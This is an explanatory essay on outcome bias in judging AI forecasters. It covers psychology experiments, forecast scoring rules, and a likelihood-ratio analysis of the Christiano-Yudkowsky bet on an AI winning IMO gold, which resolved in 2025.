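# Outcome bias in judging AI risk forecasters after a single event

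## What outcome bias is and how it affects trust in AI forecasters

Outcome bias is the tendency to give an outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence when judging the quality of a decision or forecast. It matters in forecasting the future of artificial intelligence (AI), where people use past results to choose whom to believe. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain level by a certain year, a striking hit or miss should clearly change trust in that person somewhat, since good forecasters are right more often than bad ones. But psychologists have found that outcomes sway people even when they already have all the information they need to judge the reasoning directly.

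Several kinds of people forecast AI and its risks. Some are researchers who argue about the subject in essays and occasionally give a numerical forecast or make a bet, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did over when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others write scenarios, which are dated narratives of what might happen; the best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. Organisers of forecasting tournaments put AI questions to superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Expert panels, usually made up of machine-learning researchers, give the year by which they expect machines to be able to do a particular task.

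Few of the claims AI risk forecasters make have resolved, meaning that the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. Many concern dates a decade or more away. Others have no date, or use words like "transformative" that two readers may apply differently to the same event. If the gravest claim, that AI might kill or disempower humanity, came true, there would probably be no one left to score it, and an uneventful year is only weak evidence against a forecaster who put the risk at 10% over a century. So readers judge forecasters by the few short-range predictions that have resolved. Each of these affects a forecaster's reputation more than a single forecast would affect a meteorologist's, because weather forecasts can be checked daily.

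### Scoring a single forecast

A probability forecast states how likely a specific event is, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a given exam by the end of next year. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster has called 100 events 70% likely and about 70 of them happened, she is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a single 70% forecast cannot show it because the event either happens or does not.

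A single forecast can still be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. Here are the scores for three possible forecasts, using natural logarithms.

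| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. MacKay (2025) explains the term in *Who has the best probabilities*, using his mathematics department's football-prediction tournaments. For example, someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% to look bold, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, the same as if she knew nothing and said 50%.

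The choice between Brier and log scores matters most for probabilities near 0 and 100%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity. When MacKay's department switched its tournament to log scores, some players gave one result a probability of 100% towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. In arguments about AI risk, one side may say 1% and the other 0.01%. If the event occurs, their Brier scores will be almost the same, but their log scores will be far apart.

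In the row for 70%, the same forecast from the same evidence scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, these differences largely cancel out. On a single question, a reader sees only one of the two scores and has to judge how much of it is due to the forecaster.

### The experiments

The standard experiments on that problem are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). Outcomes often do provide information about the quality of a decision. If a patient dies, for example, the surgeon may have overlooked a warning sign that outsiders cannot see. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, and varied only the result. The result then provided no further information about the quality of the decision, so any effect it had on subjects' judgments was a mistake.

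In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read one version in which the operation succeeds and, elsewhere in the questionnaire, another in which the man dies. They rated the decision itself on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

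Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap between ratings of successes and failures was 0.70 points. The students rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%. They rated the rest equally, and many explained that they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, one was unsure and seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

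Subjects reading the medical stories may have doubted that they had all the relevant information, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could choose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, subjects rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from 30 to −30. When he took the sure $200, they rated that choice higher if the gamble he turned down would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

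Trust in forecasters depends less on how people rate one decision than on what they expect of the decision maker next time. Baron and Hershey also tested whether outcomes affect that expectation. They asked 29 people to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most. The instructions made clear that other hospital staff carried out the operations, so the results could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey also excluded the competence ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. Good results still raised predicted competence by 3.4 points on average. That shift is small, but it came from a single case, and the correct shift was zero.

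Their last experiment most resembles deciding whether to defer to a forecaster. In it, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. If the first card was red, switching was a slight mistake, because a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck is mostly red. If it was black, switching was sensible. The classmate who lost had therefore reasoned better than the classmate who won. Of the students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of those who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less. About half of each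 group did not change their willingness.

It is less clear why people do this. Baron and Hershey suggest that judging by results is a good rule of thumb that people also use where it does not apply. They also suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments consistent with it. After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death would seem a stronger objection to operating than it did before. When subjects rated the importance of each argument, Baron and Hershey found this pattern for physicians' decisions about surgery but not for patients' decisions, and they could not explain the difference. Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One subject wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

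The 1988 result has been cited more than a thousand times, but it came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same two cases in 1988. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, since they used one scenario and a different design. Their design is more realistic, though, because people who hear about a real decision normally hear only one ending.

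Most participants in their sample thought that the outcome *should* count, and rated its importance above 4 on a five-point scale, whereas almost none of the few students asked in 1988 had thought so. (The participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given.) This complicates the idea that people who show outcome bias are breaking their own standards. It also makes the bias harder to correct, because people who believe in the rule have to be persuaded to give it up, not just reminded of what they already believe. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too, with an average rating of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

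Everyone in the replication knew the outcome when they rated the decision, so we can't tell from it whether people give too much credit for success or too much blame for failure. The card-deck experiment did include a rating taken before any result, and willingness to defer rose after wins and fell after losses.

### Lucky goals and unlikely eruptions

People who judge performance for a living make the same mistake. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, the economists Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the post or crossbar. Whether such a shot goes in depends on a few centimetres that no player controls. They explain in an article for The Conversation that they collected 2,387 of these shots that went in and 10,679 that did not, and matched each goal with misses struck from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. They could find no difference in skill or performance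 between the scorers and the others. Yet journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Better play after the goal did not explain this.

According to a release from Page's university, UTS (2019), a lucky goal helped players most when it was critical to the result of the match, and it helped up-and-coming players more than established ones. It normally makes sense to learn more from one performance by a newcomer than from one by a veteran, because the newcomer has a shorter record. But these goals were almost no evidence of skill, so newcomers deserved no more of a boost than veterans. AI forecasting has many newcomers and few long records, so the same pattern there would favour people who became visible through one lucky call.

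Such rewards can compound. Gauriot and Page point to a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, where those who just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed it, although they had not published more in the years after the award. A forecaster's career could go the same way if one correct forecast brings an audience and people then take the audience as evidence of skill. In experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people underrate the role of chance, attributing both successes and failures to skill or effort.

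People may hear a forecaster's probability as a promise. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied what happens to a scientist's credibility when an event the scientist called unlikely occurs. In their first experiment, 291 people read about a volcanic eruption in progress. A volcanologist in the scenario said that lava was unlikely to reach a point 3.5 kilometres away, gave the chance as 20%, or used both the word and the number. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, then learned that the lava had gone past that point and rated the expert again.

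Credibility fell in every condition. It fell most when the volcanologist had used only the word and least when the forecast was a bare number, which participants also judged the least incorrect. In a second experiment, with 243 new participants and stories about a flood and a forest fire, credibility again fell most with the word, and it fell less, and equally, with "20%" and "10–30%". A third experiment, with 246 people, compared narrow and wide ranges and found no reliable difference, but participants who were less at ease with numbers lowered their ratings of the expert more.

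Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so even a forecaster who gets the odds exactly right will sometimes see one happen. Some of the fall in credibility may still be justified, because these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's, knew nothing of how the expert had reached the figure. The lava's advance gave them a slight reason to suspect that the true chance had been higher than 20% and that the volcanologist had missed something. The difference between formats is better evidence of bias, because the experimenters meant "unlikely" and "20%" to convey the same probability. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" draws readers' attention to the event not happening, so they feel contradicted when it does. They also cite work in which people asked to complete a sentence beginning "It is unlikely that" chose outcomes beyond anything in the data they were shown, as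 though the word meant impossible. Essays about AI often use "unlikely" and "I would be surprised if", and writers who express doubt this way risk losing more credibility than their beliefs may deserve.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. It often appears together with outcome bias, and people confuse the two. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He told some subjects how a story had ended and asked what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave.

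Baron and Hershey describe two ways an outcome can affect how someone judges a decision. In the first, hindsight bias, the outcome raises the judge's estimate of how probable it had been, and that estimate then influences the verdict. In the second, the outcome changes the verdict directly, even if the estimated probability stays the same. They ruled out the first by stating the odds in the vignette, and the outcome still affected the verdict. Pezzo (2018) tested three possible explanations of outcome bias and found that none accounted for most of it. He also cites a 2015 paper by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch on how people looked back on the London Olympics, which found that hindsight and outcome effects occurred independently of each other.

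Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster gave a 30% chance that an AI would reach some milestone within four years, most others gave 10%, and it happened. A reader who now says that anyone could have seen it coming shows hindsight bias. Another reader shows outcome bias by accepting that the evidence at the time supported something between 10% and 30%, but still concluding that the first forecaster has exceptional foresight and the others are incompetent.

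A dated, written probability is a good defence against hindsight bias because it stops people from misremembering what a forecaster said and shows what others thought at the time. It is much less useful against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's subjects were told that the risk of death was 8%, and they still rated the physician's decision lower when the patient died.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can also have opposite effects on how much credit a forecaster gets. After a hit, hindsight bias makes the event look obvious, which should reduce the credit, while outcome bias increases it. After a miss, both biases count against the forecaster, who was wrong and seems to have missed something obvious. People who gave low odds to an event that happened would therefore tend to lose more credit than people who gave it high odds gain. This is a conjecture from how the two biases work, and none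 of the experiments described here tested it on forecasters.

### When judging by outcomes is justified

A fair-minded reader should not ignore results. Baron and Hershey made this point in 1988, and Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, examined when judging by outcomes is justified. They criticised research in the field for failing to establish that the practice is a bias at all. To establish that, an experimenter has to show that the outcome provided no further information.

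In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey distinguish "Actor Information", which only the decision maker had, from information that the judge shares. When the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of the decision. But if the decision maker knew things that the judge cannot see, the outcome is a clue to what those things were. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded may reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. Similarly, governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

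In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) objected that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". He also held, correctly, that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias. Inferring good thinking from a good result would be a fallacy if offered as proof. But a good result is evidence of good thinking if good thinking makes good results more likely. If the link between them is weak, the result can't support a large conclusion.

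Suppose 100 commentators each make one confident prediction about AI. Half of them understand the field, and their predictions come true 80% of the time. The other half are guessing and are right 50% of the time. After the event, 40 of the informed commentators and 25 of the guessers have been right. A reader who knows nothing else about one of the successful commentators should put the chance that she is informed at 40 in 65, or about 62%, up from 50%. For a commentator who was wrong, the chance falls to 10 in 35, or about 29%. Staying at 50% because "it was only one prediction" ignores evidence, but a reader who is 95% sure of having found an expert after one correct prediction has made the error that Baron and Hershey measured.

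How much weight an outcome deserves therefore depends partly on how much of the forecaster's reasoning readers can see. Some AI forecasters publish their data and models, so a reader with enough time can check whether a trend line fits or an assumption holds, and the outcome adds less information. Others give a date and appeal to intuition or private knowledge, perhaps from inside a company with a commercial interest. Outsiders may then have little except the results to judge them by.

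Even if an AI forecaster disclosed everything, the forecast would still differ from a spin of the roulette wheel. The experiments gave people the odds, but no one can look up the true probability that an AI will do a certain thing by a certain year. Baron and Hershey allow for this difference with another card example. Drawing from a deck of unknown make-up teaches you something about the deck, which isn't true of an ordinary deck when the card is put back each time. A forecaster's model of AI progress is like a claim about the unknown deck, so an event that happens far earlier than the model predicted is some reason to doubt the model, however carefully its makers reasoned. The experiments show that people respond to outcomes that carry no information. They do not measure how much of the response to a real AI forecast is excessive, because some response is usually justified.

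Gauriot and Page use as their benchmark the economist Bengt Holmström's "informativeness principle", which holds that an imperfect signal of performance should be rewarded to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. The coaches in their study violated it by rewarding luck. Ignoring results also violates it, and this is especially tempting in forecasting because a forecaster can always say "I only said 70%", which is sometimes a good excuse. The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, held that a decision is a bet and should be evaluated by the stakes and the odds, never by the outcome. That works for a gambler at a fair table, but a forecaster's job is to estimate the odds. If outcomes could never count against forecasters, someone with fluent arguments and bad numbers could keep people's trust for decades.

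## How much one resolved prediction can show: the Christiano-Yudkowsky mathematics bet

Odds give a shorter way to calculate the 62% in the example of the 100 commentators. Informed commentators were right 80% of the time and guessers 50%, so an informed commentator was 1.6 times as likely as a guesser to be right. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 1.6 gives 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The 1.6 is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

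### The likelihood-ratio rule

The shortcut comes from Bayes' theorem. Take two models of AI progress, A and B, and an event E. Once E has happened, the probability that A is the right model is

P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

Here P(A) is how much a reader believed A beforehand, and P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is right. The same equation holds for B. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves

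P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

So the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. P(E) drops out, which helps because nobody knows it for an AI milestone. To apply the rule to people, a reader replaces each model's probability with a forecaster's stated probability. That substitution causes most of the difficulty with the bet described below.

Ratios from successive events multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. A ratio of 2 is one bit of credit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 1 is none. A difference of 0.69 between two forecasters' log scores, measured in natural logarithms, is also one bit.

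### The bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps were more likely. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would resolve soon and on which they would give different odds. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six problems, each marked out of seven, over two days. About the top 8% of contestants win gold.

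Christiano (2022) wrote up the terms that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the IMO would reach gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to raise the number if he wanted more credit for a win, and after an email exchange treated it as exactly 16%.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit | Even odds become |
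|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

The second row is log2(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to gain so little because both men thought gold was unlikely.

Christiano pointed out that betting gives the same numbers. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points of credibility, and the market price of a bet on gold is 12%, the average of their forecasts. If they follow the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximize a bankroll's long-run growth, each man's points are multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's market price. Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667 if there is a gold, or 955 and 1,045 if there isn't.

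Before the event, Yudkowsky and Christiano could each expect to gain much less than one bit from the bet. If the true chance of gold was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

The likelihood ratio also measures only how well Yudkowsky did relative to Christiano. Both thought gold was unlikely, and Yudkowsky thought there was an 84% chance against it. His Brier score on the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

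### July 2025

Two companies reached gold at the 2025 contest. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Google announced its own the following Monday. Willison (2025) noted that both scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems. The threshold for gold was 35. The IMO's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

Christiano had already written down the terms on which he would concede. They appear on the page for Manifold's play-money prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025, spend no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems and win gold without partial credit. A company could not run a hundred systems and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The market stood at 45% shortly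 before the contest, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and then resolved yes, which Christiano confirmed.

The terms mattered because the two men had predicted slightly different things. Yudkowsky's prediction was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which would allow a later attempt at the same problems. Christiano wrote that he would have given that version about 10%. Against 10%, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned 0.68 bits, about a third less than under the bet's actual terms. Both versions came true.

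In a second forecast, Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and no AI solved problem 6, the hardest in 2025. For this reason Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, thought the result of the bet less than clear-cut. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so we can't compute a likelihood ratio. If he had said 8%, the outcome would have shifted the evidence back toward Christiano by 0.06 bits.

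### Why Christiano withdrew the doubling

In his original post, Christiano added that someone who gave the two men equal weight before should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. A commenter objected that this did not follow, and suggested a ratio of about 1.05 in Yudkowsky's favor after a gold, or 1.005 in Christiano's favor without one, mainly because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the doubling to a footnote, where he still called it a natural way to assign weights but said it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

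Christiano wrote that the bet was between a few hours of his own thinking and a few hours of Yudkowsky's. Readers want to know whose model of AI is better, and the numbers in the bet were an imperfect guide to that. Readers may also have other evidence about the two men that overlaps with this result, and counting both in full would count the overlap twice.

The ratio of 2 could shrink to 1.05 if little of the gap between the forecasts came from the two men's general views of AI. The forecasts lie four percentage points either side of their average, 12%. Suppose half of that distance came from each man's general view and half from whatever else he was thinking that week. Then the chance of gold was 14% if Yudkowsky's view is right and 10% if Christiano's is, a ratio of 1.4. If only 7% of the distance came from their views, the ratio is 1.05, and no gold would have favoured Christiano by a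 ratio of 1.006, close to the commenter's figure. The commenter did not give this derivation, and nobody has measured the share, so a reader could defend 1.2 as easily as 1.05. But a ratio of 2 assumes that the forecasts came entirely from the two worldviews, which neither man believed.

Christiano's own account of his 8% suggests that the share was small. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within the week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. No AI progress had happened in between. Writing on Manifold before the 2025 contest, he blamed the low starting point on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field (he had been an IMO contestant) and on adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked out the forecast he most disagreed with. An opinion that an opponent picks for its weakness is a poor sample of the rest. But Christiano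 wrote that the main reason for the miss was that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Christiano had also described the bet's limits in 2022. He wrote that it mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It said little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment in theorem proving had been low, so a jump there would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields, which was closer to their real dispute. Yudkowsky complained in the comments that he had offered several predictions that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the end of the world. They could not turn these into a bet that would pay out in time.

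Yudkowsky may not have been unusual in beating Christiano's forecast. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would have sided with him, but he was uneasy and said he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. If the commenter was right, the gold medal result counts against Christiano but doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from most of the field. A researcher who said 32% would have gained one bit of evidence over Yudkowsky, the same amount Yudkowsky gained over Christiano.

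Another person in the thread did post a number, 30%, and when asked for the reasoning, said it was "just an intuition" that the problem would prove easier than most people thought. By the rule, this commenter beat Christiano by 1.9 bits and Yudkowsky by 0.9. Most readers would not now follow an anonymous commenter's timelines over either man's, and they would be right, because applying the rule mechanically gives credit for a number regardless of how it was produced.

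### The person, the model and the world

An outcome like this gold medal can change a reader's view of the forecaster, the forecaster's model, and AI itself, possibly by different amounts. For the forecaster, the case above suggests a factor between 1.05 and 2, probably near the low end.

Readers can check the beliefs behind Christiano's 8% forecast against how the gold came about, as well as whether it did. He had thought that if gold came, it would probably come from a traditional theorem prover, in a lucky year when four solved problems were enough. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, unfamiliar combinatorics. General-purpose language models won gold in a year that required five solved problems, which counts against his view of how it would happen. However, the problem they failed was a hard one in combinatorics, which fits his view of what they would find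 difficult. Someone who looks only at the 8% misses both findings. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. He could widen them without conceding anything about Yudkowsky's beliefs.

Christiano was prepared to change his views about the world much more. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.) It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise from roughly human abilities to far beyond them, from 30% to 50%.

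These figures also imply likelihood ratios. Going from 25% to 40% takes the odds from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, a ratio of 2. Combined with Christiano's overall 8% for gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% if it was not. To be consistent, he should have lowered his 25% to a little under 24% after four years without gold. The takeoff figures imply a ratio of 2.3. His update about AI was therefore as large as the doubling of Yudkowsky's weight that he withdrew. This is reasonable because a machine solving Olympiad problems is direct evidence about AI, but it bears on Yudkowsky's judgment only through a number he gave without much study.

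Two things should reduce the update for someone reading the news in July 2025. First, Christiano had said that his own update would be "somewhat more limited" if gold came in only some of the years and without the hardest problem, which is what happened. Second, most of the evidence was already public. A Google system had reached silver in July 2024. In crowd forecasts that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median date for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Readers who had followed this and still moved from 25% to 40% on the day would have counted the same progress twice.

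Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues for a very small update in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The contest normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which is "brutal" on Chen's scale. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, from a US competition, and the 2024 silver-medal result included one rated 40. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder. Epoch AI did find the models' reliability new, because they had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

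This argument is stronger because Epoch AI (2025) had called medals "a fickle metric" before the contest and explained how an easy set of problems could make gold uninformative. But in the same forecast, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually hard. It wrote that solving either problem would mean, at a minimum, a leap forward in writing proofs. Two language models then solved problem 3. Afterwards Epoch AI called the progress incremental, arguing that this year's problem 3 was unusually easy. It probably was, since over 15% of the human contestants solved it, more than any problem 3 in ten years. A reader scoring Epoch AI should still count this as a 5% event that happened. Greg Burnham, who wrote the forecast, did say at the time that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs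 so soon.

Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from the same gold medal. He was impressed that general-purpose models won it working in ordinary language without tools, whereas the 2024 system was specialised and took longer than the contest allows. The two assessments are compatible, because someone who in June 2025 already expected a specialised prover to win gold learned little from the medal itself but a good deal from the kind of system that won it. None of this changes the bit of credit, which depends only on the numbers Christiano and Yudkowsky gave in February 2022.

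### When one outcome should move opinion a lot

A correctly called coin toss gives one bit of evidence that the caller can foresee tosses, because someone who can would give the result a probability of 1 and a guesser would give it a half, a ratio of 2. A single event can give much stronger evidence only if the losing side thought it very improbable. Christiano put gold at 8%, so the largest possible ratio against him was 1/0.08, which is 12.5 or 3.6 bits, and only a forecaster who was certain of gold could have achieved it.

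Philosophers have studied large updates of this kind in a debate about prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if it was built to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been built to. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines a subject who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Nobody has reason to believe that prediction. Another subject writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 come out exactly as written. Almost everyone then expects the hundredth to be right too. By the rule, reciting known results is no evidence of an ability to foresee tosses, because a guesser could do it just as easily, while 99 correct predictions provide 99 bits of evidence. Even a reader who began at a million to one against such an ability should reach about even odds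 after 20 correct predictions.

In Maher's historical example, far fewer successes were enough. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev used gaps in his periodic table to describe three elements that no one had found. Chemists were sceptical, but one of them then isolated gallium, which matched the first description, and a few years later another found scandium, which matched the second. The Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third, germanium. His table already covered 62 elements, so two more could hardly matter as data. Maher argues that they mattered as evidence that Mendeleyev's method worked, because a method that found false patterns would almost never have correctly described an unknown element in detail.

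The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out his reasoning. People who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, he argued, and that reason strengthens the theory. If the theory was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing. Keynes is nearly right about the commenter who said 30% on a hunch, because one success is slight evidence of a reliable method and the commenter offered no other reason. But he can't be right about the 99 tosses, because a long enough run of successes is itself a reason to think the predictor knows something, even if nobody can say what it is.

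Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a more practical account in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theory with enough adjustable parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern, which makes it worse at forecasting. They compare Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, with Annie Accommodator, who sees all the data first. If outsiders can inspect both theories, they can score each by its fit to the data minus a penalty for every adjustable parameter, and it no longer matters who predicted what. If they cannot, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit. So accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a defect only where nothing guards against overfitting. By the same reasoning, an AI timeline model with published equations and few adjustable parameters deserves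 some trust before any of its forecasts resolve, while a model that its makers adjusted privately until it matched the past does not deserve that trust until later events support it.

In Marc Lange's variation, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Everyone can now see the pattern, so the person who predicted the tosses in advance seems hardly more believable about the next one than the person who only watched. Likewise, a forecaster who predicts that an obvious trend will continue earns little credit over others who can see it too, however long the trend lasts.

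The best-known single test that moved opinion took place during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, describes how two British expeditions, one to Sobral in Brazil and one to the island of Principe off West Africa, photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to measure how far its gravity shifted their apparent positions. Newtonian physics implied a shift of 0.87 arcseconds at the sun's edge, while Einstein's general relativity implied 1.75. Before the expeditions sailed, Frank Dyson, the astronomer royal, told one of the party that there were three plausible results: no shift, the Newtonian half shift or Einstein's full shift.

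History of Information gives the results as 1.98 ± 0.12 from Sobral and 1.61 ± 0.3 from Principe. If the margin is a standard deviation and errors follow a bell curve, the Principe result was about 19 times as probable under Einstein's theory as under Newton's, which is a little over four bits of evidence. (If it is a "probable error", the narrower margin astronomers often quoted then, the ratio is about 4.) The same calculation for Sobral gives a ratio above 10 to the power of 17, which no one should believe, because it assumes that small random errors were the only ones. The main telescope at Sobral lost focus during the eclipse and gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The 1.98 came from a different telescope, and a reader who allows one chance in a hundred that it also had a hidden fault should bring the ratio down to a few hundred at most, which is still strong evidence from one event.

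The astronomers left out the 0.93, and critics later accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe party and admired Einstein's theory, of discarding data he disliked. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives a general reason for such suspicion. Nobody can have bent data to fit a theory that did not yet exist, but someone testing a prediction may want it to succeed. Kennefick finds the charge against Eddington weak because Dyson, who had been sceptical of relativity, made the decision about the Sobral plates. Dyson's team had reported the blurred images in June, before measuring them, and a 1979 reanalysis supported his judgment. In 2025, Christiano's written terms gave similar protection against biased judgment, and it helped that the man who confirmed the gold lost the bet because of it.

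General relativity had no adjustable part that could have turned 1.75 into 0.87, so a measurement of half the predicted shift would have seriously undermined the theory. Neither Christiano's nor Yudkowsky's view of AI implied a definite probability of a gold medal, and both views would have survived either result with little damage. The likelihood ratio from the eclipse therefore applies almost in full to the theory, while most of the one bit of evidence from the Olympiad doesn't carry over from the forecasts to the views behind them.

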